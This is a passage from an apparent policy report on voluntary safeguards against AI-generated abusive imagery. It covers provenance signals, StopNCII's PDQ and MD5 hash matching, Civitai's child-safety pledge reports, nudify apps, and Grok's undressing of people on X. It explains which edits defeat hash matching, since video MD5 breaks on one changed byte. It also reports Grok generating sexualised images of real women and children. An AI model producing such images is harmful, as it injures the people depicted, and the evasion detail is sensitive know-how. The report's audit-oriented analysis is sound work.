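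A chatbot can judge a picture by its appearance, which gets harder as generators improve, or look for a provenance signal in the file. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required companies to put such signals in the images their tools generate. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots were not looking for them. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It read the metadata, identified AI images more often than before, and gave less certain answers, telling users what the metadata showed and advising them to look for other evidence. That caution is right when a signal is missing, since many AI images have none.

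These results show that adding signals achieves little if the products people consult don't use them. They don't show whether the social networks kept their promises to read Content Credentials, because the Brennan Center tested chatbots, not feeds.

### Whether labels change minds

The last step, whether a label changes what viewers believe, is the hardest to test from outside. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* reports an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands, who saw false images about climate change or immigration. The experiment compared how well AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes (corrections written by other users) reduced belief in the image and the claim it supported. Overall, the three did not differ significantly. On immigration, community notes worked best, especially among participants with strong anti-migrant views.

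A lack of difference between three kinds of warning does not mean that none of them works, but it gives no reason to think that an AI label is better than the other two. The AI label is also a narrower message, because it covers only how someone made the picture and not whether the claim is false. An honest campaign poster may carry the same label as a fake ballot raid. Auditors who count only whether a label appeared would score both posts as successes, so they should also record whether the label's wording would have warned anyone about the fake.

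## Checking whether shared image matching is used: StopNCII

A StopNCII partner agrees to compare the pictures on its service with a shared list of hashes and to review any matches. This commitment is easier to check than most promises about abusive media, but the comparison runs on the partner's own computers, and a company's listing as a partner doesn't show that it is running the comparison.

### From the victim's device to the partner's moderators

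1. The victim selects up to 20 images or videos on their own device. They must be the person shown, have been an adult at the time, and still have a copy.
2. StopNCII's software computes a hash of each file on the device. The files never leave it, and the victim can delete them afterwards.
3. StopNCII stores the hashes, sends them to its partners, and gives the victim a case number and a PIN. It keeps no names, so it can't recover a lost PIN. Companies that join later receive the older hashes too.
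4. Each partner computes hashes of the content on its own service and compares them with the list.
5. If two hashes match, the partner checks the picture against its own rules and decides whether to remove it.
6. The victim can look up the case to see whether a partner has blocked an image, though updates may take three to five days. They can also withdraw the case, but partners reserve the right to keep enforcing their rules against an image they already know about.

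Nobody at StopNCII sees the picture, so nobody there can confirm that it is intimate. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, calls a hash "unverified" if nobody had established that the image was abusive when the hash was added to the list. Someone could submit an embarrassing but ordinary photo to get it taken down. The partner's review guards against this, so a partner that reviews a match and leaves the picture up may be acting correctly.

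### Why one changed pixel does not defeat the match

For photos, StopNCII uses Meta's PDQ, a perceptual hash, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. For videos, it uses MD5, an exact hash that matches only identical files.

The documentation for one version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a software package website, describes how the program turns a picture into a 256-bit hash. PDQ shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, and smooths it down to a 64 by 64 grid. A mathematical transform then describes the grid as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. PDQ keeps the 256 broadest patterns and records each as a 1 if its value is above the median and a 0 otherwise.

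Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* illustrates the general idea with a much simpler hash of 25 bits, which records whether each part of a picture is lighter or darker than average:

01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Suppose a slightly altered copy of the picture gave this hash:

01000 01010 0101**1** 01111 110**0**1

The two hashes differ in two places, so their distance is 2. PDQ hashes are compared in the same way, and the recommended rule is to count two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer. In an example from another PDQ package on pkg.go.dev, two 256-bit hashes differ in 8 bits, so the pictures count as a match.

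| Pictures compared | Bits that differ | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical files | 0 | Yes |
| The example in the documentation | 8 | Yes |
| The most different pair that still counts | 31 | Yes |
| One bit further apart | 32 | No |
| Two unrelated pictures, on average | About 128 | No |

The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about half of their 256 bits, as two series of coin tosses would. For coin tosses the standard deviation is 8 bits, so a distance of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real photos are less random because many have similar layouts, but accidental matches should still be rare.

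Changing a single pixel defeats MD5 matching but not PDQ matching, though people often claim it defeats this kind of matching in general. PDQ shrinks and smooths the image, which spreads the effect of one pixel so thinly that few bits of the hash, if any, change. StopNCII's *FAQ* may have added to the confusion by describing the technology as detecting "exact matches" without separating photos from videos. It correctly warns that cropping or filters can prevent a match, since larger edits can push the distance between hashes past the threshold.

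Videos are much less well protected. StopNCII hashes them with MD5, which works on a file's bytes rather than its appearance, so changing even one byte gives a visually identical copy an unrelated hash. Harlan and colleagues list this among the scheme's main limitations. StopNCII advises victims to hash a few screenshots as well, which may match the thumbnail that usually accompanies a video. Perceptual hashes exist for video, so StopNCII might be able to fix this weakness by changing its method.

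A partner that sets the matching threshold too low will miss altered copies, while one that sets it too high will have more innocent pictures for its moderators to review. Two partners with the same list could therefore catch different numbers of copies, and StopNCII's public explanations don't include a threshold that all partners must use.

### Who joined, and who can be shown to use it

For each service, the table lists the date it joined or announced its plans, and the most specific account of its matching in SWGfL's announcements, press reports and company statements.

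| Service | Joined or announced | Account of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | At launch, December 2021 | Meta helped build the tool, which grew out of its own detection systems |
| TikTok | December 2022 | General support, with no description of its matching |
| Bumble | December 2022 | None; no longer listed in late 2024 |
| Reddit | Early 2023 | Describes its system and scans new posts |
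| Bing | September 2024 | A pilot, with one figure for images acted on |
| Google Search | September 2025 | Testing when announced; not clearly confirmed since |
| Bluesky and F2F.com | November 2025 | Announcement only |

Reddit's account is the most useful because it goes far beyond a statement of support. In SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*, Reddit said it had built a matching system on its own servers, regularly copied StopNCII's hashes into an internal database, and scanned "live traffic" against them. This covers new posts, but Reddit did not mention searching posts already on the site. Other partners should also say whether they search existing posts, because a picture posted the day before a victim creates a case will stay up if the partner checks only new uploads.

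In the same announcement, Microsoft more cautiously described its work in Bing as a "pilot". According to The Star, Microsoft had integrated the system into the search engine two months earlier. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a pilot could cover only some image searches, so the term does not establish how much of Bing the matching covered.

The partner list is also a poor count of the services that use StopNCII's hashes. In November 2024 it had twelve entries, three of which (Facebook, Instagram and Threads) belonged to Meta. SWGfL added the link-shortening company Bitly and the risk-management firm Resolver that month, and Bluesky, the adult-content site F2F.com and SafetyKit a year later. X joined in between. Resolver, SafetyKit and Cinder provide safety tools to other businesses, and Cinder also gives organisations access to the hashes. A small website could use the hashes through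 one of these firms without being listed as a partner.

StopNCII's website also names companies that have donated to the charity, which does not show that they use image matching. Its *Supporters* page thanks Discord, the social app Yubo and the payments company Block for donations. It also lists GitHub, whose workplace giving scheme donated in recognition of hours that employees had volunteered. To check whether a company uses matching, a reader has to find it on the partner list and then look for evidence of matching. *Programme Partners* describes use of the technology as part of a full partnership, but the published terms include no start date for matching and no test that a partner must pass.

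### Whether Google's matching went live

Google refused to join for some time. The Star reported that in April 2024 Google told British lawmakers it had "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database". Hunt announced the partnership on Google's behalf in September 2025, with matching to begin within months. A spokesperson said at the time that the company was still testing the technology and would have to change its processes and infrastructure over time.

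Eight months later, STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quoted Google as saying it had invested in protections "including hash matching". The statement did not mention StopNCII, and Google could have been referring to its own lists of images it had already removed. PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* reported that Google also introduced a simpler way to request the removal of explicit images from Search in 2026. That tool starts with a request from the victim, so it is not evidence that Google matches images against the shared list.

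As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced that StopNCII matching was running in Search, though it may have started without an announcement. Google is therefore best listed as "announced, use unconfirmed" until it gives a start date.

### What two million protected images means

StopNCII has grown quickly. About 12,000 people had created cases after its first year. SWGfL announced one million protected images in November 2024 and two million in November 2025, the latter from more than 785,000 cases, or about two and a half images per case.

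SWGfL said in 2024 that the million was the number of hashes people had created. An image therefore counts as protected once its hash is on the list, even if no partner ever finds a match. Many people use the tool because someone is threatening to share a picture, and for them a hash that never matches may be the best outcome. The total is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many images partners stopped.

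The only partner figure tied to StopNCII comes from Microsoft, which said in September 2024 that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search by the end of August. That is substantial evidence that matching was in use. The figure can't be used to calculate what share of the list's million hashes Bing had matched, because one hash can match many copies in a search engine and others will match none.

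Other platforms' figures are harder to connect to the scheme. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 per cent, according to Harlan and colleagues, but these figures do not show how many images it found through StopNCII. X received 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024, before it joined. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat include NCII in broader categories such as adult nudity, so even a large change in the abuse could fail to show up in their reports.

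StopNCII's homepage, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, gives a removal rate of more than 90 per cent and over 300,000 images removed. These are results of the Revenge Porn Helpline, the older service that runs StopNCII, not a success rate for hash matching.

### What is missing for a success rate

To judge how well a partner's matching works, an outsider needs to know how many copies of the listed images it caught and how many it missed. Suppose a partner's system flags 1,000 pictures in one month, and reviewers confirm that 900 are copies of listed images. Users then report another 300 copies that the system missed.

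- **Precision**, the share of flagged pictures that were correct, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent.
- **Recall**, the share of copies that the system caught, is 900 out of 1,200, or 75 per cent.

The second figure is probably too high, because users won't report every copy that the system missed. If a careful search found 600 missed copies, recall would be 900 out of 1,500, or 60 per cent. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) suggests that companies look for missed images through user reports, complaints and samples of content that the system did not flag.

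There should also be a separate count of correct matches that the partner left up because its own rules allowed them. The time from upload to removal also matters, because even if a partner eventually removes every copy of a picture, thousands of people might see it first.

Partners publish almost none of this data, but SWGfL probably has some of it. The case page can show a victim whether an image has been blocked, which suggests that partners send information back to StopNCII. If so, SWGfL could publish yearly totals of matches and removals for each partner without revealing anything about individual victims. These totals would show which partners had reported no matches, though they would not measure recall.

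Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), issued with its decision to recommend hash matching, says the evidence suggests that it is "an effective tool" for detecting these images. That is a reasonable judgement about the method, but results for each company are still needed, because hash matching works much less well with a bad threshold or on only part of a service.

### New fakes, and pictures the victim has never seen

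A hash identifies a particular picture, not the person in it. A nudify service can produce many different fakes from one ordinary photo, and a hash of the first will not normally match the next. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, told The Star that if an image is synthetic or entirely different, "the hash is not going to trap it".

Wright was more hopeful in an Ofcom (2026) announcement, saying that people can hash intimate images, including AI-generated deepfakes, so that platforms can block them before anyone shares them. The two statements are compatible, but the second applies only if the victim obtains the fake before it spreads. Someone being blackmailed with a fake may have a copy. Someone whose colleague makes one in secret will usually find out after it has been posted, and StopNCII can then help only against further copies. Harlan and colleagues add that the service's explainer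 video focuses on leaked private photos, so victims of fakes may not realise they can use it.

Requiring a copy of the picture also excludes some of the people with the most to fear. In the report that STV News republished, ITV News interviewed two women whose former partners had raped them while they were unconscious and, they say, recorded it. One said that many women in this position feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that a victim would need to report an image only once, and every site covered by Ofcom's recommendation would then receive the hash. The victim would still have to find the first copy.

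Adam Dodge of End Technology-Enabled Abuse, an advocacy group, made a similar criticism of Google's plans. He called them "a step in the right direction" but argued that a company with Google's resources could remove more images without waiting for victims to create hashes. He has a point, especially about images that a platform has already judged to be abusive, because the platform can hash those itself.

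StopNCII has no effect on services that never receive its hashes. Some of the sites that need it most seem to have waited for legal requirements before adopting it. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), several of 25 high-risk services Ofcom had contacted were only then installing StopNCII's system, under new UK rules on matching. Some other services had instead blocked UK visitors, so their pictures remain available elsewhere.

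### How SWGfL hopes to reduce the burden

SWGfL's main answer is to let organisations, as well as victims, add hashes. Meta has announced that it will send StopNCII the hashes of intimate images it removes from its services. If someone reports a picture to Instagram and Meta removes it, the other partners could look for it even if the victim had never heard of StopNCII. Because Meta has already reviewed these images, their hashes are also more reliable than anonymous submissions.

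In late 2025, SWGfL planned to automate the distribution of hashes from companies to its other partners. It was also developing a pilot for a Global Clearing Centre, through which trusted charities could submit reports and use the StopNCII system directly. The centre should help people who can't face handling the pictures themselves. Neither plan deals with fakes that nobody has reported. Sharing hashes more widely also makes errors more harmful, since a wrongly listed picture could disappear from several sites at once.

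SWGfL also argued that "compliance alone will not solve the problem" and called on companies to share hashes across platforms. Wright said that the infrastructure existed and the technology was "proven". He is right about the basic method for photos, which companies used before StopNCII existed. His claim is less convincing for videos while the service relies on MD5, and the figures needed to prove the scheme's results are still missing.

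### Why a shared tool is easier to verify

StopNCII gives every partner the same list and the same basic task, so an auditor could test them all the same way. By contrast, to check whether a company was "seeking to" detect deceptive content, the wording in the election accord, an outsider would have to judge the company's effort.

With the partners' agreement, SWGfL could add the hashes of some harmless pictures to the list. An auditor would then upload exact and slightly altered copies to each service from ordinary accounts, along with unrelated pictures as controls. The partner's logs should show matches for the copies and none for the controls. The auditor would have to see the logs because a partner's reviewers should leave a harmless picture up even if it matches. No one would have to handle an abusive image, so the test avoids the legal obstacle to testing AI models for CSAM.

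The test would also show how a partner uses the system, which a list of logos can't. If the exact copies produced no matches, the system would not be working on that part of the service. If only the altered copies went undetected, the threshold might be too strict. Uploading a picture before adding its hash to the list would show whether the partner also searches older posts. Repeating the test every few months would reveal whether a company had switched the system off but kept its logo on the page.

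A partner could still pass while matching only some kinds of post, so the auditor would have to test profile pictures, comments and videos separately. SWGfL would also be an awkward choice to run the audit because Meta helps to fund StopNCII, RedGIFs donated to it in 2024, and the charity depends on persuading more companies to join. Thorn has a similar problem with the child-safety principles, but an outside auditor could check StopNCII's partners, with SWGfL supplying only the test hashes.

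## Small signatories and services that never signed

Three small companies signed the child-safety principles along with the large ones, and much of the trade in fake nudes happens on services that signed no pledge. When a small signatory or one of these services lacks a safeguard, outsiders have to work out why, because that determines the remedy.

| Explanation | What would show it | What might fix it |
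|---|---|---|
| Breach | The company does what it promised not to do, or stops doing what it promised | Publicity, or removal from the list of signatories |
| Neglect | The company could act and puts it off | A deadline, and somebody who can impose a cost |
| Lack of capacity | The company can name the money, equipment, technique or legal permission it lacks | Shared tools, funding, a change in the law, or a smaller service |
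| Non-membership | There is no promise | Law, or pressure from the firms that supply the service |

A small company can blame almost any failure on a lack of capacity, so it helps to check whether it has also skipped steps that require few resources.

### Civitai's first year

Civitai is a website where people publish image models for others to download or, in some cases, run on Civitai's servers. It is a small business with a large audience. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, with a little over $5 million in venture funding.

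Thorn published three quarterly reports on the company, and Portnoff and Simpson covered the rest of the year to April 2025.

| Report | What Civitai reported | What Thorn listed as missing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Filters and human review of prompts and uploads; a hash list of removed images | Checks on models before and after hosting; matching against verified CSAM hashes; provenance signals; child-safety notes on models; a plan against nudify tools |
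| October 2024 | No progress, "citing other work priorities"; over 120,000 flagged prompts | The same |
| January 2025 | Scanning of generated images; a ban on nudify tools; over 252,000 flagged prompts, 183 models removed, 17,436 accounts banned, 178 reports to NCMEC | Much the same, including the model checks |
| April 2025 | 338,292 flagged prompts; 282 models taken down; 191 reports to NCMEC | Model checks; child-safety notes; provenance that survives tampering; consistent removal of nudify tools |

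Civitai made progress. By April 2025 it was attaching metadata to every image generated on its site and had shown users almost 1.7 million warnings. But none of its reports included checking models before hosting them, the most important measure for a company whose business is hosting models.

### What the numbers prove

Thorn did not verify these figures. If accurate, they show that Civitai ran filters and had people review what the filters caught, but not what share of the abuse it stopped.

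The counts of flagged prompts are running totals. If the October figure is also a running total, Civitai flagged about 120,000 prompts in its first six months, 132,000 in the next three and 86,000 in the three after that. The number of attempts or the sensitivity of the filter could have changed. Not every flagged prompt was an attempt to make CSAM, since Civitai put those attempts at 100,000 of the first 120,000.

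The count of 17,436 banned accounts is probably the weakest figure, though it looks like the strongest. Civitai wrote in its summary of 2024 that it had banned 17,500 users that year for breaking its terms "or for being bots". The two figures are so close that they are probably the same count, in which case many of the bans had nothing to do with children.

According to the same summary, Civitai removed 4,500 models in 2024 for all reasons, including duplicates, or 1.4 per cent of the models published that year. That implies about 320,000 new models, so the 183 removed models are equal to about one in 1,750. Because nobody tested the other models, nobody can say whether the 183 were nearly all of the dangerous ones or a small fraction.

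In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload models built to produce CSAM. In April 2025, it reported 380, although both figures should count from the day it joined the pledge. A change in what Civitai counted would explain the drop, but Thorn published both figures without comment.

The reports to NCMEC are the best evidence, because a human reviewer confirmed each image first and NCMEC should have its own record of receiving it. But they cover only images made on Civitai's servers, because Civitai can't see what people make with models they download and run at home.

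Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined thousands of models on Civitai. They found none designed to produce photorealistic images of minors and judged that the site enforced this rule well. They read names, tags and descriptions but generated no images, so they would have missed a general-purpose model that could produce such images without advertising it.

### Neglect or lack of capacity

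Civitai's missing model checks are not a clear breach of the pledge's wording. Signatories promised to assess their own models before hosting them, but Civitai has none. They promised to host other people's models "in a way that minimizes" the number that can produce CSAM. Thorn reasonably concluded that a host can't minimise that number without measuring it.

Civitai told Thorn that no automated technology existed for assessing models. It said it had researched testing them with fixed prompts on a dedicated group of processors, but lacked the hardware to do this for the whole site. It expected to launch a trial system later in 2025. Civitai's explanation has some merit, because at 320,000 models a year it would have had to test almost 900 a day, and American companies cannot legally test directly whether a model will produce CSAM.

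The explanation doesn't account for the other gaps. Thorn also wanted Civitai to add a child-safety section to the form developers fill in when they upload a model, and Portnoff and Simpson suggested relying on the answers when a model couldn't be tested directly. Civitai could then refuse a model if its developer gave thin or doubtful answers about the training data. This would require a few extra questions and someone to read the answers. A year after signing, Civitai was still "evaluating" the idea, partly because it wanted to avoid inconveniencing users who followed the rules.

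The fairest finding is that the company's failure was mostly, but not entirely, neglect. It cited "other work priorities", which is an admission that it chose to do something else. It reported using about a quarter of its development time on moderation tools, but it put much more of that effort into catching users than into screening the models it offered them. If it couldn't check 900 models a day, it could have accepted fewer.

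The promise to remove nudify tools is unqualified, so Civitai came closer to breaking that one. It banned all such tools in January 2025, regardless of whom they targeted, a clearer rule than the pledge requires. It had removed 19 by April. Its moderators enforced the ban by periodically searching titles and descriptions, and Thorn found no consistent process for enforcing it.

### Deepfakes of adults

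The best-known complaint about Civitai concerns something the child-safety principles don't cover. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between them. Not all the people depicted were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Most of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing model a new subject, and their makers needed as few as 20 pictures of a person. (The often-repeated figure that 96 per cent target women comes from a separate set of about 2,100 models that the researchers labelled by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face.)

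Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people at the time, but it did not clearly prohibit the models that make them. A developer could comply by choosing modest example pictures, even if the tags included "porn". The rule was badly designed, and the pledge did not address it.

Ghosh and colleagues found that Civitai neglected to enforce a clear rule. They collected 4,847 "bounties", paid requests that Civitai users posted for others to fulfil, from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for a real person's likeness, and 289 of those targeted women. Civitai banned requests for real people's likenesses in August 2024, yet they continued, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. Civitai's standard notice about respecting real people appeared on 86 per cent of the non-explicit requests but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58 per cent). The number of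 explicit requests is small, but it is odd that the site missed the more serious cases more often.

### What payment companies achieved

In May 2025 Civitai banned all depictions of real people, including innocuous ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" that the company had to meet that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

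404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that payment companies had already forced Civitai to stop users earning money from content showing real people and to make that content harder to find. Its card processor still cut it off from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*, and users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card.

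After the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Zurich researchers cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban achieved in days what years of criticism and Civitai's own rules had not. Comparing it with the pledge is a little unfair, because deleting models tagged "Celebrity" is much easier than testing every model for hidden abilities. Still, the payment companies had leverage that Thorn lacked, because Civitai needed them.

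Payment companies are not accountable to anyone for their content rules, and the ban removed harmless portraits along with the rest. Their power over a site also lasts only as long as the site needs them. In April 2026 Civitai split in two, with family-friendly content on civitai.com and adult content on civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, which blamed pressure from payment processors. *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), published by a competitor, Sogni, describes civitai.red as taking only cryptocurrency. Neither source is ideal, but if Sogni is right, the card companies have lost their power over the part of the business that worried them.

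Civitai was still operating in July 2026, when Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* recorded new features on both sites. The pledge has no end date, so it should cover both. A second annual report would have had to show whether the promised system for testing models ever launched.

### Invoke and Metaphysic

Invoke sells an image-generation service and also gives away a version that people run themselves. It reported 73 abusive prompts in October 2024, 2,822 in January 2025 and 3,302 in April. The increase between October and January is probably at least partly due to a change in monitoring, because Invoke replaced an outside tool with its own in that period. Invoke said it had not expected so many attempts on a commercial service.

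Invoke sent all 3,302 prompts to NCMEC. Civitai flagged a hundred times as many but sent only 191 reports, because it reported only confirmed images. Counts of reports to NCMEC therefore can't be used to rank companies unless the companies use the same threshold for reporting. Invoke also has no data from the free version, where Thorn found no measures to discourage users who ask for abuse material and no way for them to report a model that produces it. A company can't monitor software on other people's computers, but it could add a warning message or a reporting link before release.

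Metaphysic reported no progress in October 2024 because it was raising funds, and none in January 2025. By April it had carried out two trial stress-tests but still had no regular programme, because it had chosen to work on its training data first. The pledge made no exception for funding rounds, so this was neglect too. This neglect mattered much less than Civitai's, because only Metaphysic's employees could use its models, and they worked on film footage whose subjects had consented. A score based only on the number of gaps would not reflect this difference.

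Both firms' last accounts under the pledge appear to be those in the annual report, which cover the period to April 2025.

### Models that nobody can recall

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an early open-weight image generator from the family Stability AI is best known for. Portnoff and Simpson report that it has been confirmed to be able to produce CSAM, and that it was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums in November 2024. It was also popular with other users. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, though some of those were probably automatic downloads by other software.

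Stability AI's transparency report covers its video, image, 3D and audio models in the year to April 2025, but the company cannot delete copies of its models that people have already downloaded. It can change its terms, and from 31 July 2025 it prohibited using its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would leave Civitai's own image generator on 30 July. The new terms therefore worked on a company that wanted to comply, but an offender running an old copy at home can ignore them.

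The pledge has more force over hosts, because a host that signs can refuse or alter a model. Civitai had fitted the models on its servers with small add-ons that suppress a chosen concept, which it calls semi-permeable membranes. It was testing them on one series of downloadable models and meant to extend them to everything derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which would help with new downloads from Civitai. Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues counted those 3 million monthly downloads, has not signed the child-safety principles.

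### Where the models went

Many of the models Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found just under 200 deepfake models there in December 2024. After Civitai's ban, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models, according to 404 Media. The two counts used different methods, but that alone can't explain such a large increase. The uploads were still only a tenth of what Civitai deleted, so the ban probably reduced the supply.

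AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Hugging Face's "Spaces", demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a browser. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman on a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the nearly 500 Spaces the researchers audited showed any sign of moderating their output.

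The researchers also set up their own Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Of the requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or sexualise a person. AI Forensics put the share aimed at minors at 6.7 per cent, while a follow-up note gave "up to 4.5%", probably of all requests rather than only the sexual ones. People who seek out such image-editing tools are not typical of Hugging Face's users, many of whom are researchers and businesses. Even at the lower figure, though, roughly one request in 22 may have sought abuse material.

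Lack of capacity is a poor excuse here. Hugging Face hosted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026 (AI Forensics, 2026) and can't inspect each by hand, but it could start with the nine most popular. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), explains what an automatic check would need to do. Because some people make explicit images with consent, flagging nudity isn't enough. The check also has to establish that the person in the uploaded photo is still recognisable in the result. A nonprofit has worked on such a check, so Hugging Face, a company worth billions, could too.

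Hugging Face signed the separate principles on image-based sexual abuse in September 2024, and its own content policy prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cited that policy in a letter to the company's chief executive two days after AI Forensics published. Anyone judging the company has to use the 2024 principles and its own policy, because the child-safety principles don't bind it.

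Some companies have acted against abuse without signing a pledge. The video-generation company Runway is not on Thorn's list, but its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes provenance signals, human review of flagged content and 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai that is also not on the list, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

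### Nudify services and the companies they depend on

A company that makes money from a nudify app will not sign a pledge to shut itself down, but it finds many of its customers through companies that did sign. Under the principle "Prevent our services from scaling access to harmful tools", signatories promised to remove nudify services from their platforms and search results. An app's success on a signatory's platform is therefore evidence of how well the signatory has kept its promise.

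| Service | Signatory involved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Google, Microsoft | The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least one such tool in the first 20 results on Google and on Bing in 2025 |
| App store | Google | The Tech Transparency Project counted 483 million downloads of nudify apps from Google's and Apple's stores |
| Video | Google, through YouTube | YouTube and X together sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026 |
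| Advertising | Meta | Meta described operators who set up new web addresses after it blocked the old ones |

The YouTube figure is also the Institute's, as summarised in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Neither it nor the download figure gives Google's share separately, and the other companies counted, Apple and X, never signed the child-safety principles. Even a small share would be a lot of people, and Google had signed long before the periods both figures cover.

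The wording refers to services used to "nudify" pictures of children, so signatories such as Google could argue that it doesn't cover an app advertised for photos of adults. That argument would be weak, because the same app works on a photo of a fifteen-year-old and its operator has little reason to check. Invoke raised the more practical difficulty that it can't always tell whether somebody built a model to undress people or the model is merely able to. That is a fair point about an unlabelled file, but it doesn't apply to an app that advertises what it does.

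Companies that supply an image site's computing can matter as much as the site itself. Before the pledge existed, OctoML generated Civitai's images on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML ended the relationship after the press coverage. Amazon later signed the principles, but they refer to platforms and search results, and it is unclear whether renting out servers counts as either.

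OpenAI had at least blocked nudify sites from ChatGPT's search, but Meta gave the fullest answer of any signatory. It prohibits promoting nudify apps, even in advertisements that contain no nudity, and checks most advertisements automatically within 24 hours. It had also begun to share information about these apps through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies warn each other about predatory accounts.

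In June 2025 Meta also sued the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong, to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. The lawsuit goes beyond the pledge and targets an operator that had promised nothing. It is also a sign that Meta's advertising checks had failed, since Meta wouldn't need a court order against an advertiser it could reliably keep out. One case won't do much about other operators, who can change their names and web addresses more cheaply than Meta can sue them.

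According to Bradbury (2026), in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites in September 2026 that carried deepfake videos of about 1,200 people, the largest known seizure of its kind. These sites distributed the videos, so the tools used to make them may still be available elsewhere.

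## X and Grok: one company under several pledges

Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok filled X with sexualised pictures of real people. By then X had joined some of the schemes against abusive media but not others. Its sister company xAI, which makes Grok, had made different promises, so the two have to be judged separately.

### What X and xAI had joined

X signed the election accord in February 2024, and the accord's commitments lapsed at the end of that year. While they were in force, X told Senator Warner that it was "exploring" ways to detect AI-made posts. SWGfL announced X as a StopNCII partner at its London summit on 17 September 2025. Neither X nor xAI signed the child-safety principles. X may have signed the 2024 principles on image-based sexual abuse, but the record is unclear.

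Both companies had also made promises elsewhere. X Corp. has been a member of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse online, since July 2013. xAI had joined none of the three main schemes, but it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The chapter commits signatories to identify risks that include CSAM and NCII.

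By January 2026 xAI owned X, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since taken over xAI. Because X and Grok have the same owner, X can hardly claim it had no say over the tool on its own network.

### What the feature allowed

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people make adult content on Grok's own website. On X, anyone could tag @grok under another person's photo and ask for an altered version, which appeared publicly in the same thread. After xAI extended Grok's image editing in late December, users asked it to undress women and children.

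*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why it mattered that Grok operated within X. Someone making a sexual fake used to have to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X a single public reply did all of this, often with the victim's photo already there. Most of the safeguards described so far depend on those steps being separate.

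- **28 December 2025:** the @grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this was not a company statement.
- **31 December:** Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's output then jumped from 311,762 images in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation.
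- **2 to 3 January 2026:** the account admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. Musk wrote that users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.
- **8 or 9 January (accounts differ):** X limited image generation by @grok to paying users.
- **14 January:** X announced that @grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

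### How many images

Three groups measured the output separately.

| Who counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
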